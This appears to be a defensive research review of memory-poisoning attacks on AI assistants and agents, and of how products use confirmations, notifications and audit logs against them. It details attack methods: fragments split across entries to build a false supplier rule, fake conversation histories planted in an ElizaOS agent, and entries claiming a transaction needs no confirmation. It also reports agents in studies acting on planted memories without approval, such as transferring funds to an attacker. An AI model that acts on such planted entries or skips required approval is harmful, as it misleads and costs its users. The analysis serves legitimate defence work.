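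Rollback restores an earlier snapshot of the whole memory, so nobody needs to identify the harmful entries or know how they relate. But the finance manager's fragments arrived over two months, so restoring a snapshot from before the first one would also erase two months of useful notes. Restoring one from just before the last fragment would break the attack and lose much less, but the other two fragments would remain, and the attacker would have to replace only one. Rollback can also bring back information that the user has since asked the assistant to delete.

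Recovery is harder still when the assistant has already learned from a planted entry. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent used harmful procedures while developing new ones. Removing the original procedures restored little of the agent's lost performance, while removing everything derived from them restored more but not all of it. A usable record must therefore include what the assistant built from an entry, as well as where the entry came from.

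### Checking actions and locking the files

A defence can also check the action an agent is about to take, instead of its memory. The number of entries that led to the action then doesn't matter. The strictest version is to block outgoing messages, as in Piet and colleagues' tests.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested a milder defence on an OpenClaw agent connected to real Gmail and Stripe payment accounts. They planted false memories, altered the files that define the agent's role and its owner, or installed malicious add-ons, then gave the agent requests that could lead to harm, such as an improper refund. Without a defence, the attacks on memory succeeded 89.2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate fell to 17.5% when the agent had to work through a checklist before acting, which covered points such as the user's intent and whether the action was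 reversible.

The researchers counted any pause to ask the user as a successful defence, so part of this improvement comes from asking more questions. The checklist was also much weaker against malicious add-ons, which still succeeded 63.8% of the time because their code could run without the model examining it. The checklist would probably not help the finance manager, because a supplier recommendation is reversible and matches what she asked for, which leaves little for the checklist to flag.

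Wang and colleagues then tested protecting the memory files themselves by telling the agent to be cautious about changing them and to wait for the owner's approval before writing. To see how this affected legitimate changes, they compared attacks with harmless requests of the same form, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details.

| Model | Attack writes, unprotected | Attack writes, protected | Wanted writes, unprotected | Wanted writes, protected |
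| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

On average, protection cut attack writes from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also cut wanted writes from 100% to about 6%. The agents wrote far less of both and showed little sign that they could tell attacks from wanted updates. Sonnet 4.5 let through a slightly larger share of the attacks than of the wanted updates.

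The protection was an instruction to the model, which explains how some writes got through without approval. A lock enforced by program code could stop such writes, but it would also hold back updates the owner wants. Many of those updates would presumably go ahead once the owner approved them, so how serious this drawback is depends on how often the assistant asks and how carefully the owner answers.

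## How do products tell users about memory changes?

A user's approval can protect memory only if the product asks for it before saving the change. Of the six products described here, only GitHub Copilot has current documentation saying that it does this. The others tell the user afterwards, record the change for an administrator, or leave users to check for changes themselves.

| Arrangement | What the user sees | When | How to undo a write |
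| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent writing | Nothing, except on a settings page | Whenever they look | Find the entry and delete it |
| Notification | A message that memory has changed | After the write | Follow the message to the entry and delete it |
| Confirmation | The proposed entry, with a choice to approve or refuse | Before the write | Refuse it, or delete it later |
| Administrators' log | Usually nothing | Afterwards, if someone investigates | An administrator finds and removes the entry |

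### Silent writing with a settings page

In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a version of ChatGPT's memory that a background process compiles from many conversations. The announcement, *Dreaming*, says users can review the result on a summary page. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that by September this version was the default, and users saw individual entries only if they switched back to the older list. In a forum thread, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complained that they had relied on the list to configure ChatGPT.

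OpenAI describes the summary as a high-level view that may leave out details. In the certificate example, it could mention the finance manager's auditor but omit the certificate. A Sources link might help her more. It may appear below a reply when ChatGPT uses personal context, and it lists the chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed. This could show her all three planted entries beside the recommendation they produced, although OpenAI warns that Sources can be incomplete too.

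To remove a saved memory from ChatGPT completely, the user has to delete the entry, the chat it came from, and any copies in the summary, uploaded files or connected apps. An option called "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete the source. If one of the finance manager's entries came from an email in a connected Gmail account, ChatGPT could find the claim there again after she deleted the entry.

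Gemini works similarly. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), it generates "personalised insights" from past chats and offers a summary that the user can view, edit or delete. Users can stop it from using a particular chat by deleting that chat. If the information came from a connected app, Google tells users to delete the chats that mention it and also disconnect the app, because Gemini could otherwise find the information again in either place.

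Google lets users decide how often Gemini asks before taking an action, with choices such as "Allow once" and "Always allow". For memory, it instead describes a switch that turns the whole feature on or off and a summary that users can correct afterwards.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, from a summary to a list. Claude's older memory was a summary updated every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* (August 2026) describes the newer version as a list of topics that Claude adds to during a chat. The user can open, edit or delete each topic in the settings, and a correction applies to every later conversation. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories that came from it. A list makes a planted entry easier to find and remove, but the user still has to choose to check it.

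### A notification after the write

ChatGPT's older memory could show a "Memory updated" message in the chat. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, by Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the MPBench team), includes a screenshot of a notification that followed a write the user hadn't requested. In Zaman and Hoque's own tests of ChatGPT, some saves produced no message. OpenAI's help page from late October 2026 describes the summary and Sources but doesn't mention "Memory updated".

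Claude notifies users about some memory changes. By default, it doesn't save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. The first time it declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user turn such saving on. If the user does, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves something sensitive, so that the user can review it. Mobile apps too old to display the notice can't save information about these topics. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive entries it has already saved.

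None of this would alert the finance manager, because the name of her company's auditor is ordinary business information that Claude could save without a notice. The categories are based on what people may want to keep private, and an attacker can choose claims that fall outside them.

### A confirmation before the write

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, tried asking users to confirm some memories. At the time, a second model extracted memories from the user's chats in the background, according to Cursor's documentation. The agent could also save a memory itself, either on request or when it detected something important. In July 2025, version 1.2 added user approvals for the background memories "to preserve trust", according to Cursor's *Agent Planning, Better Context & Faster Tab*.

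In the forum thread *Memories on start up?*, a user called bulawow reported opening the Cursor editor and seeing a pop-up in the bottom left corner that described a memory and had buttons to accept or deny it. The user accepted, then asked on the forum what the feature was. Another participant reproduced the problem and said that the request should have appeared when Cursor created the memory. This is only one person's experience, but it shows how a product can obtain approval from someone who doesn't know what they are approving.

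As far as is documented, the approvals did not last long. In Cursor 2.1, released in November 2025, users could no longer find their memories in the settings. A support reply in the forum thread *Are my memories gone?* said that Cursor had removed the feature intentionally, and explained how to export memories into a file of rules. But in January 2026, a reply in *Memory tool dissapeared* said that only the management screen was gone and the feature still worked, although the user had already reported that the agent could find no memory tool. In a third thread, *Can't clear memories*, a user of version 2.2 reported that the agent still had access to 32 memories, with no way to delete them.

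GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, shows a permission prompt before using its memory tool, store_memory. Since May 2026, the prompt has also shown who the change will affect, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*. A user-level preference is visible only to that user and applies to their work in every repository. A repository-level fact is visible to everyone who contributes to that repository.

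The difference in scope matters for security because a planted repository-level fact that one contributor approves can enter the sessions of colleagues who never had a chance to refuse it. Repository owners can review and delete these facts, and users can delete their own preferences. When someone tells Copilot to forget a memory, it directs them to the right settings page and, where voting is available, votes the memory down. An administrator can also turn memory off for a repository. Copilot then stops storing and reading facts for that repository, but the existing ones remain.

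### Logs for administrators

With an audit log, a security team watches for memory changes instead of the user. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (June 2026) describes two automatic checks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Classifiers look for prompt injections and remove them before anything reaches memory, and a check called Task Adherence compares every explicit memory write with what the user was trying to do. When a memory changes, the organisation's audit log records it in a field called MemoryUpdated, which analysts can combine with other security data to investigate incidents or create alerts.

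The certificate entries would probably pass both checks. They contain no command for a classifier to strip out, and Copilot could save them as useful background without an explicit request. The log would show three updates over two months, among the ordinary ones. Microsoft aims to trace a memory from its source document to its effect on later work. With a complete trace, an analyst could work backwards from the odd recommendation to the three documents, but someone would first have to notice that the recommendation was odd. The organisation can undo the change with its existing tools for searching and removing company data.

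Claude's business plans give administrators less visibility. Anthropic logs when an organisation's owner turns memory on or off, but not when members edit their memories. Owners can't view those memories in the settings, although standard data exports include them. Limiting access protects employees' privacy but makes an attack harder to investigate.

### Who starts a memory write?

OpenAI has described saved memories as details that users explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. Two studies of real accounts, both based on the older list, found that such requests were rare.

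Dash, Wu and colleagues studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested their own data under EU privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of them. The researchers searched the user's message before each memory was saved for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". They found explicit requests for 84 memories (4%), made by only 25 participants.

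Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, collected in February 2026. To find explicit requests, they searched for phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, accepting text that was at least 80% similar to allow for typos and spelling variations. They chose that threshold after checking 200 messages by hand, because a looser one counted casual questions, such as whether ChatGPT remembered the news, as requests. They found explicit requests behind 4.64% of the updates, or about 327.

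Searching for phrases could miss a request such as "from now on, answer in Portuguese", or wrongly count a question about how to save a file. But the true share could be 20% only if the searches missed about four in five requests, which seems unlikely in both samples. Users may also have liked some of the other 95%, since someone who mentions a new job may be glad that ChatGPT remembers it.

Companies also plant explicit requests through "Summarize with AI" links on their websites. A phrase search would count these requests too, because they look as if the user had typed them. A product that skipped confirmation for explicit requests would let such links write to memory unchecked.

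### How many confirmations would users face?

These studies allow a rough estimate of how many confirmations users would have faced if ChatGPT had required a separate one for every automatic write and none for explicit requests. Suppose a user sends 20 messages a day, or 600 a month.

| Conversations counted | Automatic writes | User messages | Messages per write | Confirmations a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
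| All conversations, in four countries | 6,724 | 1,086,489 | 162 | About 4 |
| Only those with a write, mostly US and Europe | 1,966 | 22,971 | 12 | About 51 |

The first estimate, from Zaman and Hoque, is probably too low. Their message count covers 1,057 users, including 291 with no recorded memory updates, and can include messages sent before ChatGPT gained a memory in April 2024. They also grouped updates by conversation, so one update in their count may contain several writes.

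The second estimate is too high because Dash, Wu and colleagues counted messages only from conversations in which ChatGPT had saved something. Participants had at least 100 conversations each, or 8,000 in total, so the 1,058 conversations in the sample were at most 13% of the total. A typical user would have faced between one confirmation a week and nearly two a day. Over two months, that would be between 7 and 103 ordinary confirmations, and the certificate attack would add three more. The finance manager might have stopped reading them by then.

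Asking only about sensitive information would greatly reduce the number of confirmations. In the study by Dash, Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o labeled 7% of memories as containing data that EU law treats as especially sensitive, such as health information. Applying that share to the higher estimate leaves about four confirmations a month, none of which would concern the auditor or the certificate.

The estimates don't apply to agents that write more to memory. In one 24-message conversation that Xu and colleagues tested, OpenClaw added 69 lines to its main memory file. If each line had needed approval, that conversation alone would have produced more requests than the higher estimate for a whole month.

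They also don't fit a memory that a background process keeps rewriting. If ChatGPT asked for approval once a day, the user would get about 30 requests a month, but each could cover changes drawn from many conversations. Zaman and Hoque believe that ChatGPT's exports no longer contain memory entries, so measuring how often the newer system changes its memory would require other data.

### When nobody is watching

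Microsoft notes that memory changes usually happen asynchronously from the user's interactions, which disrupts the usual ways of keeping a person involved. If nobody is there to answer a confirmation request, the product can leave the change pending, discard it, or save it and tell the user later.

Leaving writes pending works badly for agents that are supposed to learn from earlier runs. Cursor's Automations, introduced in March 2026, are agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a Slack message, and use memory to improve over repeated runs. Suppose one runs every hour overnight and discovers at midnight that a test fails for a harmless reason. If it can't save this without approval, it may investigate the same failure seven more times before its owner wakes up. Discarding the entry would be worse, because the next night's runs would start without it too.

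Saving first and notifying later avoids the delay, but the entry takes effect before anyone has read it. An agent could store a planted entry at 2 a.m. and act on it at 3 a.m., before its owner reads the notification at 8 a.m. Deleting the entry at that point wouldn't recall an email the agent had sent or reverse a payment it had made. MemGhost also succeeded more often during background inbox checks than when the user was waiting for a reply.

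A message about a memory change is also harder to judge when it arrives late. Someone who has just asked an assistant to summarise a brochure may recognise a claim from it. Recognising the claim is harder the next morning, when the brochure is no longer in view, or if the user never knew that the agent had read it. When a background process combines several conversations, there may be no single document or conversation to show the user.

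Users may also miss a notice because of where it appears. Claude's chat shares its memory with Cowork, Anthropic's tool for handing over longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, what comes up during a Cowork task in the cloud carries back to chat. A notice above the message box is of little use to someone who has started a task and closed the laptop.

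For some agents, it isn't obvious who should confirm a memory change. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that share what they learn with one another and store memories as files that developers can export and manage. A developer who approves an entry may not know whether it is true of a particular customer, and the customer may never see it.

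## What can a user catch by approving each entry?

Suppose the finance manager carefully reads every confirmation request in full, however many she receives. An attack can then get past her only if she can't recognise it. Whether she can recognise it depends on what the request shows her and what she already knows.

### The case for asking

Confirmation stops silent writes. Zhang and colleagues trained MemGhost on six everyday inbox requests, such as picking out urgent messages or listing things to do. None of the requests mentioned memory, so the user had no reason to expect a write. If program code holds every write until the user answers, hiding the write from the agent's reply doesn't help the attacker. The timing of the confirmation prompt is also a clue, because a user who only asked for a summary may wonder why the assistant wants to save a rule about invoices.

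Confirmation also lets the user decide, rather than a model that has just read the attacker's text. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false preference in the main tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, so its own decision about what to save is a poor safeguard. A user reviewing the resulting entry may never see the wording that led the model to propose it.

The user may also know facts that no automatic check can access. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) gives the example of a stored claim that a user has 15 Spotify playlists, when the real number is 20. The claim is worded like a true memory, so a scanner could catch the error only if it already had the right number, but the user can look it up. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a classifier flagged all 104 memory lists that contained the main attack's planted instructions, but it missed four out of five planted false beliefs when they appeared without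 the instructions.

Confirmation should therefore help most against false statements about the user. In the role grounding attack, for example, a user who had never heard of the weather service would probably reject the false preference at once.

### The exact text and a real answer

Approval protects the user only if the request shows exactly what the assistant will store. Suppose a save command has one field for a short fact and another for the new text of the whole memory file. If the request displays the first field but the program writes the second, the user could approve a note about liking short answers while the assistant stores something else. Developers can prevent this by building the request from the same text that the program will write. A summary by the model is not enough, because a misled model could describe the change incorrectly.

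The stored text also has to stay as the user approved it. If the assistant later merges the three certificate entries into one rule about payroll suppliers, the finance manager has approved each entry but not the resulting rule.

Approval must come from the user and apply to the specific memory change. In a 2025 Embrace The Red post, *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Johann Rehberger showed that Gemini could mistake a user's reply to an unrelated question for consent to save planted memories. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Techzine reported at the time that Google had responded to an earlier attack of this kind by restricting the links Gemini could display, without fixing the underlying problem. Rehberger promised to add any later fix to his post, but the post doesn't list one. Gemini now draws much of what it remembers from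 past chats, so his result may not apply to the current product.

A separate button for approving the memory change would avoid that confusion, but the person pressing it could still be the attacker. In *AI Agents in Cryptoland*, a study led from Princeton University, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency and post on social media. On the chat platform Discord, they sent an agent a message containing an invented conversation history, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. It used the same memory on the social network X, so when someone there later asked for a transfer, it sent the test-network funds to the attacker's address.

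A confirmation request in the Discord chat would have gone to the attacker, who would have approved it. The same would happen in *MemIncept*, where the attacker plants records by sending queries as an ordinary user. When several people share an assistant's memory, approval helps only if it comes from someone who wants to keep malicious entries out, such as the people an entry could harm.

### When the model decides whether to ask

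Patlan and colleagues also tested agents that were responsible for asking the user for confirmation. They used 135 multi-step tasks and 564 pairings of a task with a planted instruction. They put the planted instructions directly into the model's input, labelled as memories of earlier work. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. These came out between May 2024 and February 2025 and are now well behind the best models.

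In one version of the test, the system prompt required the agent to display the details of any blockchain transaction and wait for the user to confirm it. The table shows results averaged across the four models. DAOs are organisations that make decisions by online vote, and NFTs are digital collectibles.

| Tasks | Attack success, default | Attack success, told to ask | Harmless tasks completed, default | Harmless tasks completed, told to ask |
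| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic blockchain operations | 89.5% | 29.0% | 86.0% | 19.0% |
| Trading | 85.8% | 44.7% | 84.3% | 29.5% |
| DAOs and NFTs | 81.9% | 69.8% | 96.1% | 62.5% |

The instruction to ask for confirmation helped least with DAOs and NFTs, where the planted memories were the most manipulative. GPT-4o mini followed those memories slightly more often with the instruction (88.7% of cases) than without it (84.7%). In all three groups, the instruction prevented a larger share of the harmless tasks than of the attacks.

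The tests were automated, so nobody could answer the agent's questions. An agent that stopped to ask for confirmation avoided the attack but failed the task, which explains much of the drop in completed tasks. Whenever an attack succeeded, the agent had acted without approval. One planted memory contained an instruction to vote for a particular proposal first and a claim that the vote was already approved and needed no confirmation. Patlan and colleagues argue that such entries blend into a history that the agent trusts. The model decided whether to ask while reading the attacker's text, so the attacker could influence that decision.

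In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, a post on a Princeton University blog, d'Oleire Uquillas adds that the agent would ask for permission but keep the attacker's address as the default. This detail may be unreliable, because the post also lists Gemini among the models, whereas the paper's benchmark used only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it is right, asking for permission would help only users who noticed the wrong address.

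These results are evidence against leaving confirmation to the model. They provide little evidence about asking a person to approve memory writes, because the requests concerned transactions and the planted entries were already in memory. Patlan and colleagues suggest sending confirmation requests for risky actions by email or to the user's phone, but they did not test this. They call manual confirmation a last resort because it defeats the purpose of an agent that works by itself.

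Training worked better. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, on examples of memory attacks reduced the attacks' success rate on simpler, single-step tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model still completed harmless tasks. But the training examples and the tests both involved blockchain actions, and a model that had learned to ignore suspicious instructions might still accept a false fact about an auditor.

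### Harm that no single entry contains

Suppose the finance manager's assistant does everything right. Each request shows the exact text, program code blocks the write until she answers, and nobody else can answer for her. The three certificate entries arrive over two months.

The entry saying that she wants payroll suppliers to meet her auditor's requirements describes a sensible policy that she may well agree with. The entry naming Brook & Co. as the auditor is true. She has no reason to refuse either one unless she thinks the assistant doesn't need to know it. The false entry says that Brook & Co. requires suppliers to hold the Keystone certificate. She probably doesn't know her auditor's rules on payroll software, so she would have to ask the firm. She might do that before signing a contract, but probably not for a background note when she isn't choosing a supplier.

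Compositional poisoning breaks only one of the conditions for a user to catch an attack, which is that the harm must be visible in the entry. The attacker can tell the truth about the user's own company and preferences and lie about somebody else. The user has the greatest advantage over an automatic check when judging facts about herself, but this attack doesn't need to falsify any of them.

The user might catch more if she could see how the entries would later work together. But like a write-time check, she has to judge each entry before she has asked the question that will combine them. Even if she remembered every earlier approval, she would still have to guess that question.

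### How refusals add up

Whether an attacker gains by splitting an instruction depends on how much less often the user refuses the pieces. Let *p* be the probability that she refuses an overt entry, which contains the whole instruction, and *q* the probability that she refuses any one fragment. If the attack needs *n* fragments and she judges each independently, she accepts them all with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Splitting gets more attacks past her when

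(1 − q)ⁿ > 1 − p.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that she refuses an overt entry 60% of the time, so it passes 40% of the time. If she refuses each of three fragments 5% of the time, all three pass with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. Splitting stops helping the attacker when she refuses each fragment about 26% of the time, because all three then pass with probability 0.74³, or about 40%.

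The table shows this break-even point for other cases.

| Fragments needed | If she refuses 60% of overt entries | If she refuses 90% of overt entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37% | 68% |
| 3 | 26% | 54% |
| 5 | 17% | 37% |

The better the user is at spotting overt entries, the more suspicious the fragments can look before the attacker would do better with a single overt entry. Splitting the instruction into more fragments lowers that limit, because each one gives the user another chance to stop the attack.

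Getting past the user is only one stage of an attack. In the earlier illustration, including the user's decisions lowers the success rate from about 50% to 20% for a single-entry attack and from about 41% to 35% for a three-entry attack. The attacker still gains from splitting the attack across entries, but the break-even point drops from 26% to about 21%.

These calculations assume that her answers are independent, which is unlikely because some people are more cautious than others. If one user in ten refused each fragment half the time and the other nine never refused any, the average refusal rate would still be 5%, but all three fragments would pass about 91% of the time. Approving one fragment can also affect the next decision. After the finance manager approves a note naming Brook & Co., another note about the firm may look familiar, or it may make her wonder why her assistant keeps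 saving things about her auditor.

If she refuses each fragment 5% of the time, these connections can't change the result much. The probability that all three pass is between 85%, if she never refuses more than one, and 95%, if she always refuses all or none. If she refuses each one 26% of the time, the range is 22% to 74%. The assumption of independence therefore hardly matters for fragments that look very innocent, but whether splitting helps the attacker can depend on it when they look moderately suspicious.

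A user who refuses an overt entry has probably realised that something is wrong and can check where the entry came from. But if she refuses a note about her auditor because it seems unnecessary, she learns nothing about the attack, and the attacker can try again with different wording. If she had an independent 5% chance of refusing the second version too, all three fragments would eventually pass about 99% of the time.

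### What people accept in experiments

The abstract of *MemIncept* describes its planted entries as difficult to flag under human inspection, but gives no figure. According to Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, the measure behind this is a "Human Detect Rate", the share of injected queries that human reviewers identified as suspicious. The reviewers therefore judged the attacker's queries, which may differ from the entries an assistant makes from them. Users may also refuse to store an entry they don't find suspicious, if it is wrong or useless, so the rate doesn't measure how many planted entries they would refuse.

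Zou and colleagues came closer to testing approval. Their own attack, MemHarm, replaces up to three details in an otherwise genuine record with other values of the same type, drawn from sources such as the agent's databases, calendars and manuals. For example, a note that refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval might be changed to say that a certain customer's account is already authorised. In another case, they changed the recipient of some meeting minutes. In all 30 paired runs, the agent wrote the same email and attached the same file as it did with the genuine record, but failed the check for the correct recipient.

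The researchers hired reviewers through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each reviewer saw a memory record, its permitted source material, the agent's role and a neutral policy on what to keep. They rated whether they would keep the record as a normal and properly authorised memory without sending it for further review. The reviewers didn't know which records came from an attack and weren't asked to look for attacks. At least three people judged each record, and it counted as kept if their median rating was 4 or 5 out of 5.

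The reviewers kept 80.4% of 240 planted records and 88.7% of 240 genuine ones. Some of the records they rejected were ones they were merely unsure about. Given the sample size, the difference of about 8 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 15. Even if it were 15, the reviewers would have accepted most of the planted records.

They were much better at rejecting cruder entries. Across the main tests, they kept between 2.0% and 24.5% of the records from four older, general-purpose attacks, including the one by Dong and colleagues. *MemoryGraft*'s false records of success fell in between, at 47.1% to 55.1%. People evidently recognise many entries that contain a strange instruction, but find it much harder to catch a plausible entry with one wrong detail.

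The entries that looked normal still caused harm. In one set of tests with GPT-4o, reviewers kept 72.3% of MemHarm's records. In 62.5% of paired runs, the agent completed the task with the genuine record but failed with the planted one.

Zou and colleagues also combined confirmation with provenance checks and a memory audit in one defence. They measured harm as the average increase in the share of a task's requirements that the agent failed to meet. The combined defence reduced the average increase from 0.479 to 0.210, while an audit tool called MemAudit reduced it to 0.261 by itself. Confirmation may therefore have contributed little, but the test didn't measure its effect separately.

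The reviewers' decisions allow a rough check on the refusal arithmetic. If fragments looked as innocent as genuine records, reviewers would reject 11% of them, so three independent fragments would all pass about 70% of the time. The older attacks pass at most 24.5% of the time, while MemHarm, which needs only one record, passes 80.4% of the time. Splitting therefore helps an attacker whose only alternative is an obvious instruction, but it may not help one who can achieve the same aim with a single believable false claim.

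That comparison could change if the assistant's own users judged the entries. The reviewers did not know the companies in the records and often could not tell whether a refund limit was correct. A manager who had set the limit herself would be more likely to notice the change. Her knowledge would help much less against true fragments or a false claim about an outside firm. But the reviewers were paid to examine each record and had its source material, which a user may not have.

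No published experiment appears to have asked people to approve proposed memories about themselves, or to judge the fragments of one attack as they arrive over several weeks. A useful test would give each participant an assistant that knew their real preferences and mix planted entries with genuine ones. It would need to record which entries people refused and why, because someone who rejects a planted entry as irrelevant hasn't detected an attack and may accept the next version.

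## How do frequent notifications change what people notice?

Zou and colleagues paid their reviewers to study each memory record, but the finance manager would see her prompts in the middle of other work, after dozens of harmless ones, and might approve a planted entry without reading it. This tendency to approve without reading after many requests is usually called approval fatigue, a term that describes the behavior without explaining it.

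### Three reasons to stop reading

Suppose a user read her first 20 memory prompts carefully and now approves most new ones at a glance. One possible cause is habituation, a declining response to a repeated stimulus. Because the prompts look alike, she takes in less of each one, whether or not she believes they are safe. Another possible cause is workload. She might be willing to read every prompt, but not while she is closing the month's accounts or when five prompts arrive together. Workload could lead her to skim even the first prompt she gets.

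She might also have reasonably decided that reading isn't worth the time. If she began with no idea how common harmful prompts were and has since seen 200 harmless ones, a standard estimate (Laplace's rule of succession) puts the chance that the next one is harmful at 1 in 202. At ten seconds per prompt, she should expect to read for about 34 minutes per harmful prompt. If a planted entry would typically do her less harm than losing 34 minutes, she is right to skip the prompts.

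This reasoning assumes that harmful prompts turn up at a steady rate, but an attacker can wait until she has stopped reading them. It also assumes that she would have noticed if any of the 200 had been harmful, but the certificate attack has no visible effect until she asks about suppliers.

An experimenter could tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | If habituation is the cause | If workload is the cause | If trust is the cause |
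| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt gets a new look | Attention recovers | Little change | Little change |
| The user gets more time and fewer other tasks | Little change | Attention recovers | Little change |
| The user learns that an earlier prompt was harmful | Little change | Little change | Attention recovers |

In practice the causes reinforce one another. When a busy user skips some prompts and nothing visibly goes wrong, she trusts the assistant a little more. A high approval rate doesn't show which cause is responsible, or even that anything is wrong, because someone who reads every word of 200 harmless prompts should approve nearly all of them. To find out, researchers have to include some requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they approve.

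### Evidence from older computer warnings

People may stop reading a prompt because of prompts they have seen elsewhere. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in twelve versions that differed in features such as politeness and button text. Polite requests, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. They also recorded response times and whether people opened the online help, to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones.

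They conclude that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept this sort of dialog blindly. The experiment varied how the dialog looked, not how many similar ones each person had seen, so habituation is their explanation for the result rather than something they measured. If they are right, people might not read a memory prompt that looks like a licence agreement or a cookie banner, even the first time they see it.

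Phone permissions are a closer parallel to memory prompts, because they also interrupt something the user wants to do. When Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) did the research for *Android Permissions*, Android listed the permissions an app requested just before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory while watching them install apps. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

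These figures come from a single measurement, so they can't show that attention declined, although they are often taken as a sign of habituation. The 42% of laboratory participants who didn't know that the permissions existed may have learned to ignore the list over many installations, or they may never have looked at it. However, 20% of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect others by writing reviews of the apps. Nobody can protect the finance manager this way, because other users don't share her memory entries.

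In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Vance and their colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them the same security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. The participants had no backlog of work, and two viewings give little basis for trust, so this is good evidence of habituation in the strict sense. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because a person can process a familiar image with less effort and still act on it.

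Their 2018 paper, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer. Brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week showed that attention to the warnings fell but partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people saw permission warnings when they installed apps on their own phones, and they heeded the warnings less as the weeks went on. The decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing, as one would expect if habituation caused part of it.

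The overnight recovery suggests that the spacing of notifications matters as well as their total number. Someone who gets two memory prompts a day might stay more alert than someone who gets 14 every Monday, although the experiments did not test memory prompts.

### People do not ignore every warning

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the largest and most encouraging of these studies, used data that Chrome and Firefox collected in May and June 2013 on more than 25 million security warnings. These full-page warnings blocked a website unless the user chose to continue. Users continued past between 9% and 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the type of threat.

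Results were much worse for one warning about SSL, which lets a browser check a website's identity and encrypt the connection. When the check failed, Firefox users continued past the warning 33.0% of the time and Chrome users 70.2%. Both warnings were about the same kind of problem, so Akhawe and Felt conclude that the way a browser presents a warning can make a great difference.

It's harder to say which part of the design mattered. Continuing past the warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. Firefox also remembered the user's decision about a site by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. A Chrome user who had sensibly decided to trust her employer's badly configured website would therefore be counted as ignoring a warning each time she visited it. She might also become habituated to the warning and miss it on a dangerous site. The study found that people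 who saw warnings more often paid less attention to them, but this is a correlation, and those people may differ in other ways.

Trust could also explain some of the pattern. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, but harmless mistakes by website owners set off many of the SSL warnings. People who had learned this from experience had good reason to treat the two differently. A fifth of the Firefox users who continued past an SSL warning first switched off a default option, which also suggests that they weren't clicking blindly.

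This result disproves the idea that people always click through warnings, but the warnings that worked best appeared rarely and were nearly always right. A prompt to confirm every memory write would instead appear often, and nearly always for a harmless entry.

### Approving an AI agent's code

AI agents now send programmers a steady stream of requests for approval. When an agent writes code for a shared project, it usually submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it is added. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

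The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments fell by 22% and the number of words by 28%. When the researchers instead compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the rise in approvals was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Fifty-two percent of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

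Yu and colleagues consider all three causes and favour habituation, together with a growing workload. Their main argument is that approvals tended to rise most among the reviewers whose comments fell most (a correlation of −0.556), whereas reviewers who had simply come to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

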